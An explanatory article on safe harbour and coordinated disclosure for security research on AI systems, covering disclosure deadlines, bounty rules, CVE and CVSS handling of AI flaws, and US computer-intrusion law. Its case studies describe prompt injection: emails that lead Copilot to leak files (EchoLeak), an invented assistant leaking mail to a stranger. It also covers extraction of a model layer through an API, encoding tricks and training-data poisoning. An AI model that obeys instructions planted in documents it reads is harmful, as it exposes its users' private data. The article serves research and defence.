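# Safe harbour for good-faith security research on AI systems, and how flaws in them are disclosed

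## How vulnerability disclosure works and what a safe harbour is

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer program that someone could exploit to break a security property, such as the confidentiality or integrity of data. It might let them read another customer's files, for example. Vendors find many vulnerabilities in their own products, and academics, consultants and hobbyists find others. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of these outsiders telling the vendor, and eventually the public, what they have found. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects them from the consequences of looking for vulnerabilities, provided they acted in good faith.

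Researchers need protection because testing a system for weaknesses looks much like attacking it. A researcher and a thief may send the same requests to the same server, and laws against computer intrusion depend largely on whether the owner allowed the access.

### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher using her own account on a file-storage service notices a bug that lets one customer open another's documents. The usual description of what happens next is *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix, then publishes.

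The researcher first sends the vendor a private report that describes the bug, lists the steps to reproduce it and includes some proof that it works. The vendor's analysts check that the report is accurate. Many reports fail at this stage because they leave out details needed to reproduce the problem or because the vendor already knows about it. Developers seldom have time to handle every valid report at once, so they rank this one against the rest, a step called triage. They then prepare a remedy, ideally a patch, and the researcher may confirm that it works. Both sides publish advisories, and whoever runs the software installs the patch. Installation can take a long time when the software runs on customers' own machines. It is simpler for a hosted service, because the cloud provider is often both the vendor and the party that deploys the fix.

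An embargo is the agreed period between the private report of a flaw and its publication. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts and the more parties know about the flaw.

Before publication, the vulnerability usually receives an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds. The identifier is only a name, such as CVE-2023-24033 for a hole in certain Samsung phone modems, but it lets the vendor, the maker of a scanning tool and a hospital's IT department be sure that they mean the same hole. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that the catalogue held about 327,000 records in April 2026 and that 502 organisations could assign identifiers. OpenAI, the developer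 of ChatGPT, has its own CVE policy, under which it links each public entry to an advisory and credits the reporter on request.

A separate convention, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the target, whether the attack needs an account or some action by the victim, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. An attacker needs only an internet connection and an ordinary account to exploit the file-storage bug, but the bug exposes documents without letting anyone alter or delete them, so CVSS version 3.1 gives it a base score of 6.5, which is medium. The base score is the same whether the documents are holiday photographs or medical records, which is one reason specialists treat it as only a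 starting point for triage.

### Why 90 days became the custom

A vendor that controls the date of publication has little reason to hurry. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, describes more than a decade in which Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore adopted a policy of publishing the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it.

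The argument for a deadline is that an embargo protects users only while no attacker knows of the bug, and the longer it lasts, the more likely someone else is to find the same bug. Mayersen, in *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*, cites a study of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in which 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. A vendor that delays acting on a report for that long exposes its users to this risk, usually without telling them.

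By July 2025 Project Zero had put 2,131 vulnerabilities under the deadline, and it counted 95.5 per cent of them as fixed in time. Over seven years, one vendor became 40 per cent faster at responding to its reports. These are the team's own figures, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell from them how much of the speed came from the deadline. The team also concedes that some vendors moved its reports ahead of other people's, in which case part of the gain came from changing the order in which reports were handled.

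One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that criminals can then use it. Project Zero replies that its reports typically describe only one of several steps in an attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. This seems largely right for the intricate bugs the team studies. The argument is much weaker for a bug that anyone can use as soon as they have read about it, such as the file-storage bug. The team itself lists design flaws and logic errors among the bugs that opportunistic attackers wait for.

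No law sets the 90-day period, and other organisations have chosen different ones. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security firm Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors, long allowed 120 days. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reported that the programme then cut the period to between 30 and 90 days for bugs that a faulty patch had failed to fix. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timetable open-ended by default for bugs the company finds in other companies' software.

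The custom is now changing because of AI. Until November 2026, if a vendor patched a bug before the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that users could install it. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team has dropped those extra 30 days and will shorten the deadline itself to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It argues that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work backwards from a patch to an attack almost at once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that failed in spring 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a bug secret for five days, but outsiders who had found it independently disclosed it within hours.

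Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a similar change for bugs it finds in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, from January 2027 it will aim to publish high- and critical-severity bugs after 30 days and others after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that comes first. Project Zero does not base its deadline on severity, because it holds that a bug's severity has no bearing on how soon an attacker will find it.

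Maintainers may not be able to keep up with the reports they receive. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports were presumably recent, but the figure supports the researcher Marcus Hutchins's warning, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that maintainers will "burn out and give up".

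### Policies, bounties and coordinators

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a vendor's published rules on what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. It does not offer payment for reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is a typical example. It lists the systems and kinds of bug in scope, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. CISA and the US National Security Agency recommend that such a policy include a safe-harbour statement and avoid blanket secrecy requirements, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

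A bug bounty adds payment to the disclosure process. OpenAI introduced its bounty as an incentive on top of its existing disclosure commitments. Bounty programs have rules about who gets paid. Under its May 2026 terms, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a bug, and pays once for several bugs with the same underlying cause. A researcher can therefore do careful work, report it properly and receive nothing. This happens more often now that many people search with the same AI tools. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

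A coordinator passes vulnerability reports between finders and vendors, as CERT/CC has done since 1988. Researchers turn to one when a vendor does not answer, when the two sides disagree, or when a bug affects too many companies for one person to manage the correspondence. Anthropic plans to bring one in after 15 days without a reply. A coordinator can validate a report and propose a disclosure date, but it cannot make a vendor fix the flaw.

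### What good faith means

Most vendors protect only good-faith research, a term that now has a widely used standard definition. The definition comes from an exemption in American copyright law, and HackerOne, which hosts disclosure programmes and bounties for other organisations, reproduces it in the model statement its clients adopt. It has several elements, and a researcher has to satisfy all of them.

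The first is purpose. The researcher must access the computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Someone who looks for a bug and also copies a customer list to sell falls outside the definition, even if the bug is real. Investigating a flaw is enough, and the researcher doesn't have to fix it.

The researcher must also carry out the work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The word "designed" most naturally refers to the care taken beforehand, so an accident does not by itself mean that the research was not in good faith. Under Anthropic's rules, researchers may exploit a bug only as far as needed to prove that it exists, may not keep any data, and must report any data they come across by mistake.

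The results must also be used "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the class of devices or services concerned, or of the people who use them. Because the word is "primarily", a researcher may still gain a publication, a reputation or a bounty from the work. The wording covers a whole class of services, so work that helps a competitor's customers counts too.

Safe harbour is also limited to research on *security* flaws. Testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women is not a search for a security flaw, and HackerOne now offers a separate statement on AI research largely to cover such work.

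Extortion falls outside the definition of good-faith research. HackerOne gives it as the clear example of bad faith, and Anthropic excludes anyone who makes payment a condition of disclosure or threatens to publish irresponsibly. A researcher may accept a bounty that the vendor has offered, but may not demand one in return for silence. Anthropic's rules also forbid phishing its staff, breaking into other people's accounts and flooding a service with traffic.

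Deadlines are harder to classify. A researcher who follows Project Zero's example and announces a publication date isn't asking for money, but Anthropic wants outsiders to stay silent until it has given written notice, even though it sets deadlines for vendors when it reports flaws to them. Anthropic says it supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. HackerOne advises that neither side should decide alone whether research was in good faith, but Anthropic reserves that decision for itself.

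### Whom each protection binds

Protection can come from a statute, from a prosecutors' policy or from a vendor's promise, and these differ mainly in whom they restrain.

A statute is the strongest form of safe harbour. When a legislature writes an exemption for researchers into a law, the courts must apply it, whether a prosecutor or a company brings the case. The exemption applies only within that legislature's jurisdiction, and usually only to the law it amended. For example, an exemption from a copyright rule is no defence to a charge of computer intrusion.

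A prosecutors' policy is an instruction about which cases to bring. The best known is the US Justice Department's 2022 policy, which directs federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. State prosecutors can still bring charges and companies can still sue, and the department can withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

A vendor's safe harbour promise binds only the vendor. HackerOne explains that researchers will not face legal action "from that organization". The promise can still have some effect on legal action by others, because where the offence is access without authorisation, a public statement that the owner authorises good-faith testing makes the offence harder to prove. But a vendor can authorise access only to systems it controls, so Anthropic's policy excludes those that belong to its suppliers.

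Legal safe harbour is a commitment or law under which good-faith research does not lead to legal action. A vendor can also stop a researcher by closing her account, which is quicker than taking legal action. Technical safe harbour is a commitment not to suspend or restrict the accounts of good-faith researchers for their testing. A policy can offer one without the other. The safe-harbour clause in Anthropic's policy, for example, rules out legal action but does not mention accounts. This omission hardly matters when a researcher is testing a program on her own laptop, but if the product runs only on the vendor's servers, she cannot continue without an account.

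### An invented case

Suppose Dana, an independent researcher, pays for an AI assistant from a company called Alder. The assistant can read her email, summarise documents and draft replies. Dana discovers that it can treat text in a stranger's document as instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. Such text can lead the assistant to reveal her private messages to the stranger. She has tried this only between two mailboxes of her own, filled with made-up messages. Two other developers, Birch and Cedar, sell assistants that do the same job in a similar way. Dana suspects that both have the same problem, but she has not tested them.

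She has found a flaw, which researchers on AI reporting define broadly as a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows the violation of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. It is also a vulnerability, because a stranger could exploit it to breach the confidentiality of someone's mail. Her conduct so far fits the standard definition of good faith well. It would fit less well if she had sent the document to a real customer to see what came back, and not at all if she now asked Alder for money to keep quiet.

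If Alder has published a safe harbour, it binds only Alder, so Birch and Cedar could still raise legal objections if she tested their assistants. If she doesn't test them, she can report only a suspicion that they share the flaw. She also can't count on Alder to tell them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and concluded that recipients do not share reports with other affected groups by default, so the finder has to notify each developer herself. If she publishes the flaw once Alder has fixed its assistant, she may show attackers what to try on the other two.

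## How flaws in AI systems differ from software vulnerabilities

Coordinated disclosure was developed for bugs like the one in the file-storage service. That bug opens another customer's documents every time, a programmer can find and correct the faulty code, and the correction lasts until someone changes the code again. Several steps between report and publication depend on these properties, and Dana's prompt injection may have none of them. Alder's assistant may follow the planted text only occasionally, no programmer wrote the rule that failed, and next year's model may have the same weakness.

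### Flaws that appear only some of the time

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and, in most products, picks among the likely ones at random. The same input can therefore produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. A report of a flaw in such a model is a claim about how often the model gives the harmful answer.

Suppose the text in Dana's test document takes over Alder's assistant in 5 per cent of attempts, and Alder's triager follows her steps 10 times. The chance that all 10 attempts fail is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, in which case a conscientious triager sees nothing wrong and closes the report. An attacker who sends the same document to 100 customers has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

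| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 5% | 60% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 299 |

A useful report on an AI system therefore gives the number of attempts and successes along with the steps to reproduce the flaw. Fixes are also harder to check when an attack works only some of the time. If Alder's remedy cuts the success rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, ten retests will probably all come out clean, but an attacker with 100 targets will still probably succeed at least once.

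These calculations assume that attempts are independent. If the assistant's behaviour depends on a setting in Dana's account, or on a model version that Alder is trying out on some customers, the triager could repeat the test a thousand times on another account or version and never see the flaw.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found five that gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Meta's policy, for instance, refers to issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". The rule is sensible for most software, where a report that nobody can reproduce is often mistaken. For a language model, it also excludes real flaws that can be triggered only rarely, which an attacker can still exploit by trying often enough.

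### Repairs that may not last

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so when the behaviour is wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. In SQL injection, an old and common software bug, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Programmers can fix this by checking the text or keeping it separate from the command. But according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), such checks do not reliably stop prompt injection, because a language model treats all its input as possible instructions and ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

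A developer can respond to a flaw in an AI system by retraining the model, filtering its inputs or outputs, or removing an ability, such as loading images from outside sites. Removing an ability is the most dependable of these, but it makes the product less useful. Filtering stops only what the filter can detect. Retraining makes the bad behaviour rarer but may not end it, and the improvement may not carry over to the next model.

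Fixing one flaw in an AI system can leave the wider problem in place, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a customer's email and files. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Instructions in an email led Copilot to collect private data from the inbox and put it into a link. By January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security had found another way to use an incoming email to leak data from Copilot, even though Microsoft had a classifier to detect planted instructions.

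It is therefore hard to say when an embargo should end. With ordinary software, it usually ends when a patch is released. OpenAI asks reporters to keep quiet until "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place", but its policy does not define "sufficient". Piao and colleagues found two vendors that do not accept reports of flaws they cannot patch, and Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible".

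If a flaw can never be completely fixed, a fixed disclosure deadline means publishing an attack method that still works. Staying silent isn't obviously safer, since customers who know that an assistant can leak their mail can restrict what it reads. A vendor can also turn the report into a test and run it on every new model to check whether the flaw has returned.

### Many developers, permanent copies and unclear versions

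Developers train their models in similar ways and on overlapping data, so an attack on one model often works on others. A flaw that affects models from several developers is called a universal flaw. Similarly, a flaw in an open-source library can affect thousands of ordinary software products, but one patch to the library provides the repair for all of them. With a universal flaw, each developer usually has to devise and test its own repair.

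AI providers that share a flaw address it at very different speeds, if at all. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side channel, which is a way for a system to leak information through an incidental feature of how it operates. The researchers notified 28 providers of language models in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had addressed the problem by August, Mistral AI by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. The researchers published in November, which gave the willing providers time to act but left customers of the others exposed. Waiting longer would probably not have helped those customers, because their providers had already refused or ignored the report.

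*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports prompt-injection flaws in email agents, assistants that read and act on a user's mail. The researchers contacted 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the problem. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws behind them were still unfixed when the paper came out. The researchers kept the identifiers secret to avoid pointing attackers to vulnerable products, which also meant that the people who needed protection could not look the flaws up.

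Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but the owner of an unpatched mail server normally stands to lose from the bug and so has a reason to install the patch. A jailbreak makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the person running the model may want that output and therefore keep the old copy. An embargo can still give the developer time to improve the next model, and give companies that host the current one time to add filters, but it cannot fix the copies most likely to be misused. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to publish the working details at all, as well as when.

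The affected version of an AI product is also hard to specify. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several model families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, an API or other companies' products. Developers told them that to fix a flaw properly, they need to know the model, version, access channel and user's location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A triager who tests the right model through the wrong product may fail to reproduce the flaw, and if the vendor has changed the hosted model since the report, the researcher has no older copy on which to demonstrate it.

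### Harms outside the definition of a vulnerability

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* notes that the CVE Program accepts only weaknesses that break a security property. Biased medical advice from a chatbot may hurt people and break the developer's policy, even though it exposes no data, alters no records and interrupts no service. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other policy bypasses, and directs reports of them to separate channels.

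Vendors give reasons for drawing the line there. Piao and colleagues note that Amazon finds "no clear application security impact" to verify in some of these reports. Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Google's reason is persuasive when a user gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, but much less so when the user gets help with a weapon, because that puts people outside the session at risk.

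The gap matters because the public hears mostly about content failures. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that most of the incidents concerned content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, so the collection probably favours visible failures over quiet data leaks. Even so, a disclosure process limited to security leaves no obvious way to report a large class of known harms. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposed extending the process to flaws in general.

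### Three disclosures

Three well-documented disclosures of flaws in AI systems ended quite differently. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, by querying them, for under 20 dollars. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word, and its size reveals the model's width, which OpenAI had not confirmed. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

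The attack extracted only one layer, which is a small part of a model, and the models involved are now old. But the developers meant to keep that layer secret, and the attack obtained it through the ordinary paid interface. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. They did not have to retrain their models, because the attack relied on how much detail the interfaces returned.

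The second case is EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Aim Security found in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files and send out confidential material, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft that month. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, and Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

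The disclosure of EchoLeak took about five months from report to publication, longer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but otherwise went much as the CERT/CC guide describes. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and Aim could describe its work publicly after the fix.

The reports by Boucher and colleagues on text encoding went much less well. Computers store each character as a number, and some characters are invisible or look just like others. A person may therefore see an ordinary sentence where a model receives something quite different. Boucher and colleagues reported that a single invisible change could disrupt various commercial language-processing models. According to Piao and colleagues, the reports got little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

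The difference may be explained by what was at stake, though three cases are too few to settle the matter. EchoLeak exposed customers' files and the extraction attack exposed the developers' own property, whereas the encoding attacks mainly produced wrong outputs. Vendors' policies fit this explanation, since those that mention data access or model extraction nearly always accept reports of it and are far less consistent about harmful output. *Whisper Leak* is a partial counterexample, because it concerned confidentiality and several providers still declined to act. The number of vendors receiving a report may also matter, since EchoLeak had only one, which could not assume that someone else would deal with it.

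### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

Some people think AI flaws are special because an AI model works by rules inferred from data, and because its ability to generate text creates risks that older security models don't cover. They want disclosure policies to address AI explicitly. Others argue that the mechanism hardly matters. In their view, a command that leaks sensitive data exploits a vulnerability whether it targets a database or a language model, so a vendor with a good security process can use that process for both.

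EchoLeak is good evidence for the opposing view, that flaws in AI systems can be treated as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It could let an outsider read a company's files, which is recognisable as a security problem without a new legal category or reporting channel. *Trust No AI* takes the same approach to prompt injection generally, classifying its effects by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This approach also has practical advantages, because security teams already know how to handle data leaks, and reports sent to a separate AI channel can be delayed while two departments decide who is responsible for them.

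NVIDIA makes a related but narrower argument, that the vulnerability usually lies in the application around a model. It compares the model to a database that answers an attacker's query as designed, where the mistake was letting the attacker send the query. The argument fits extraction through an overly detailed interface. It also fits malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, where the fault lies in the file format or the loading software. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that it misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. In that case, the compromised weights are a particular file that users can identify and stop using.

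The database comparison is less convincing for prompt injection. A database has a reliable way to separate a query from the data it contains, and a programmer who ignores it has made an avoidable error. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, so an application's vendor may take every sensible precaution and still leave it vulnerable. It's reasonable to hold the vendor responsible for a resulting leak, but the vendor may be unable to remove the cause.

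Vendors and researchers can also disagree about what an AI system was supposed to permit. *Takedown* (2025) tested coding agents, AI tools that write and run software for programmers, and reported 15 security issues to their vendors. Two were duplicates, and two led to fixes with CVE identifiers. Vendors dismissed some of the others as intended behaviour, largely because the user triggers the attack, for instance by asking the agent to search the web or copy a code repository. The researchers replied that these are everyday requests and that the consequences could be severe.

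Even if both sides in that exchange accepted that only outcomes matter, they would still disagree about whether the outcome was a violation. In a conventional program, a list of permissions usually settles who may do what. An agent told to sort out a programming problem has a much vaguer mandate, and the vendor that wrote the product also interprets that mandate.

The outcome-based view works well for data leaks, unauthorised actions and code execution, and vendors have little excuse for sending such reports elsewhere just because a language model was involved. It helps little with biased advice, hallucinations or most jailbreaks, where the complaint is about what the model says, and the case for separate rules for these is strong. Advocates of the view also sometimes overstate what it supports. Once EchoLeak is shown to be a vulnerability, a triager knows that the report deserves attention,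 but not how many times to test the flaw or what would count as a lasting fix.

### Identifiers and severity scores

Until recently, vulnerability catalogues had almost no entries about AI models. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that, as of September 2022, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had only one CVE entry about a machine-learning model. That entry described how someone could use model extraction to get past Proofpoint's spam filter. Under NVIDIA's argument, such a flaw would now be attributed to the surrounding application.

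The CVE Program has moved slowly towards a similar position. By August 2024 it had published a first blog post on AI and had a working group defining what was in scope (CVE Program, 2024). The group then surveyed its members on which AI flaws deserved an identifier, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes from January 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering issues including prompt injection and bugs in the loading of model files. It told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

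This would give an identifier to a case like EchoLeak, but probably not to a tendency that many models share. NVIDIA argues for leaving such tendencies out because an identifier should help users find and repair a specific product, and a general entry on the fact that language models can be jailbroken would not help them do that. This argument is persuasive for a general weakness, but less so for a particular jailbreak that works on five named products, because their customers might well want a common name for it.

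MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) catalogues types of weakness rather than individual vulnerabilities. Version 4.16, released that year, added an entry for prompt injection, but vendors don't always use it. The public record for EchoLeak, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, lists the older, broader category for injection of any kind, so a search for the prompt-injection entry would miss the best-known example.

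Similar leaks in hosted AI systems could leave very different public records, depending on the vendor. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, which most of its customers rely on to use its models. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a leak in Copilot, even though customers did not need to do anything. The record marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and has a hyphen in place of the affected version. The CVE Board proposed a conference panel in 2025 on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", which are entries that require no action from customers. These entries still let researchers count flaws and check whether similar ones return.

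In 2026 much of the CVE Program's public work on AI has concerned a different problem, the large number of ordinary bugs that AI tools discover. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to bugs they find if they supply reproducible evidence and, where possible, the range of affected versions. Both requirements are reasonable for a bug in a web server, but they would be hard to meet for a flaw in a hosted model that appears in 5 per cent of attempts.

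Severity scores have similar difficulties. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical score of 9.3 on CVSS version 3.1, while the NVD gave it 7.5. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it remotely, easily and without an account, but only Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that there was some loss of integrity. Under the CVSS formula, the spread of damage raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the loss of integrity raises it to 9.3. It is hard to say where one component ends and another begins in an assistant designed to connect a model to someone's mail, files and chat.

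CVSS version 3.1 also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which is either low or high. Changing it to high would reduce the NVD's score for EchoLeak from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack worked half the time or once in 200 attempts. The formula gives harmful content such as dangerous medical advice a score of zero if an assessor judges that it doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability.

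Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which CERT/CC's parent institute developed with CISA, uses a few questions instead of a single number. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation, a total technical impact and an attack that could be automated. The question about automation is useful for AI flaws because repeated automated attempts can make up for a low success rate. The method still doesn't cover bias or bad advice.

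CERT/CC has treated some failures of trained models as vulnerabilities for years. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* cites a 2019 CERT/CC notice about a way to get malicious files past Cylance's antivirus products, which relied on machine learning. CERT/CC's general reporting form accepts vulnerabilities in any vendor's system, and Longpre and colleagues found that it uses no taxonomy. A report on prompt injection therefore goes through the same form as one on a faulty router, but a report on biased advice falls outside the form's scope.

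*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, suggested in April that a preliminary NIST profile for AI security could lead disclosure programmes to create separate intake categories for AI, change how they triage prompt injection and model extraction, and adjust repair deadlines for agents that cannot simply be patched. The comment period on the draft had closed by then. For now, the NVD applies its ordinary scale to AI flaws, as its score for EchoLeak illustrates.

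## When testing an AI system counts as unauthorised access in the United States

Most leading AI models run only on servers that their developers control, so an outsider who tests one is using someone else's computer. The main US law against using a computer without permission is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1984 as a narrow measure against break-ins and has widened it several times. Prosecutors can bring charges and companies can sue under the act, which has no exemption for research.

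A researcher who tests a model through her own account and sees only her own data now faces a fairly low risk under the CFAA. The risk is much higher if the test reaches another person's data or disrupts the service. Lawyers disagree most about tests that get a model to reveal or produce something its developer meant to withhold.

### What the statute forbids

Researchers worry most about the offence in section 1030(a)(2)(C), which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information from a protected computer. Courts treat practically any computer connected to the internet as protected, and seeing information probably counts as obtaining it. A stranger who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorisation. A customer who may use one part of a system exceeds her authorised access if she gets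 information from a part that is closed to her.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) creates a separate offence of knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a secret generally doesn't qualify, because the original remains intact and available, but slowing a system down can. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a union's flood of calls and emails could amount to damage because it had reduced a company's ability to use its own phones and email. Customers as well as outsiders can commit this offence. Two related provisions cover reckless or unintended damage, but only when the person had no permission to access the computer at all.

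Good motives are no defence to the access offence. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 analysis of attacks on language models, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar explain that courts ask whether the access was the person's conscious objective. Someone who breaks into a system to help its owner still does so intentionally.

A company that sues must prove one of these violations and, usually, a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so 25 hours of an engineer's time at $200 an hour would be enough. The Supreme Court has suggested that loss means the kind of technological harm that hacking causes. A researcher could therefore argue that the cost of repairing an existing flaw is not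 a harm she caused.

### What *Van Buren* settled and left open

Until 2021 the federal appeals courts disagreed about when a legitimate user exceeds her authorised access. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four courts that took a broad view and three that took a narrow one. On the broad view, a user broke the law if she had an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching an agreement or terms of service. On the narrow view, she broke it only if she got past a technical barrier to information she was not allowed to see for any purpose. Someone who ignored a chatbot's rule against reverse engineering might therefore have committed a federal crime in Boston but not in San Francisco.

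*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who searched a police database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The Court called the question "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may or may not enter an area of a computer, such as a file, folder or database. If they may, their reason for entering doesn't matter under this part of the CFAA.

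In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, the Court left open whether an owner needs a code or technical barrier to close off part of a system (Security Boulevard, *What the Van Buren Case Means For Security Researchers*, 2021). A developer could therefore still argue that its contract is enough. The argument would be stronger for a term that forbids users to open a particular file than for one that forbids them to test the model's safeguards. A ban on testing restricts what people do with access they already have, much like the rule the officer broke.

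The facts of an earlier case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, are closer to AI research. Academics planned to study employment websites by opening accounts with false details, and they challenged the CFAA in 2016, before being prosecuted. They acknowledged that the plan would breach the sites' terms. In a 2020 opinion (also published under the case's earlier name, *Sandvig v. Sessions*), the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. found that it would not make them criminally liable under the CFAA. The ruling helps anyone who audits an AI service in breach of its terms, but as a trial court decision it doesn't bind other courts, and it did not address claims for breach of contract.

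*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows why contracts still matter. hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn told it in writing to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting pages anyone can see without a password probably isn't access "without authorization". Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The appeal ruling is of limited use to AI researchers because most serious testing of a hosted model requires an account. The contract ruling is more relevant, and *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats contract law as a separate risk from the CFAA.

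### Applying the law to each kind of test

Siva Kumar and colleagues analysed the main attacks on machine-learning systems a year before *Van Buren*. They imagined a paying customer of an image-recognition service who could send queries and see the answers but not the model or its training data. They borrowed the terms of service from Google's rules for its programming interfaces, which forbid reverse engineering and disruption. Their conclusions were as follows.

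| Kind of test | Access offence, narrow view | Access offence, broad view | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so that the model gets it wrong | No | No | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possible | No |
| Inferring private training data from answers | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
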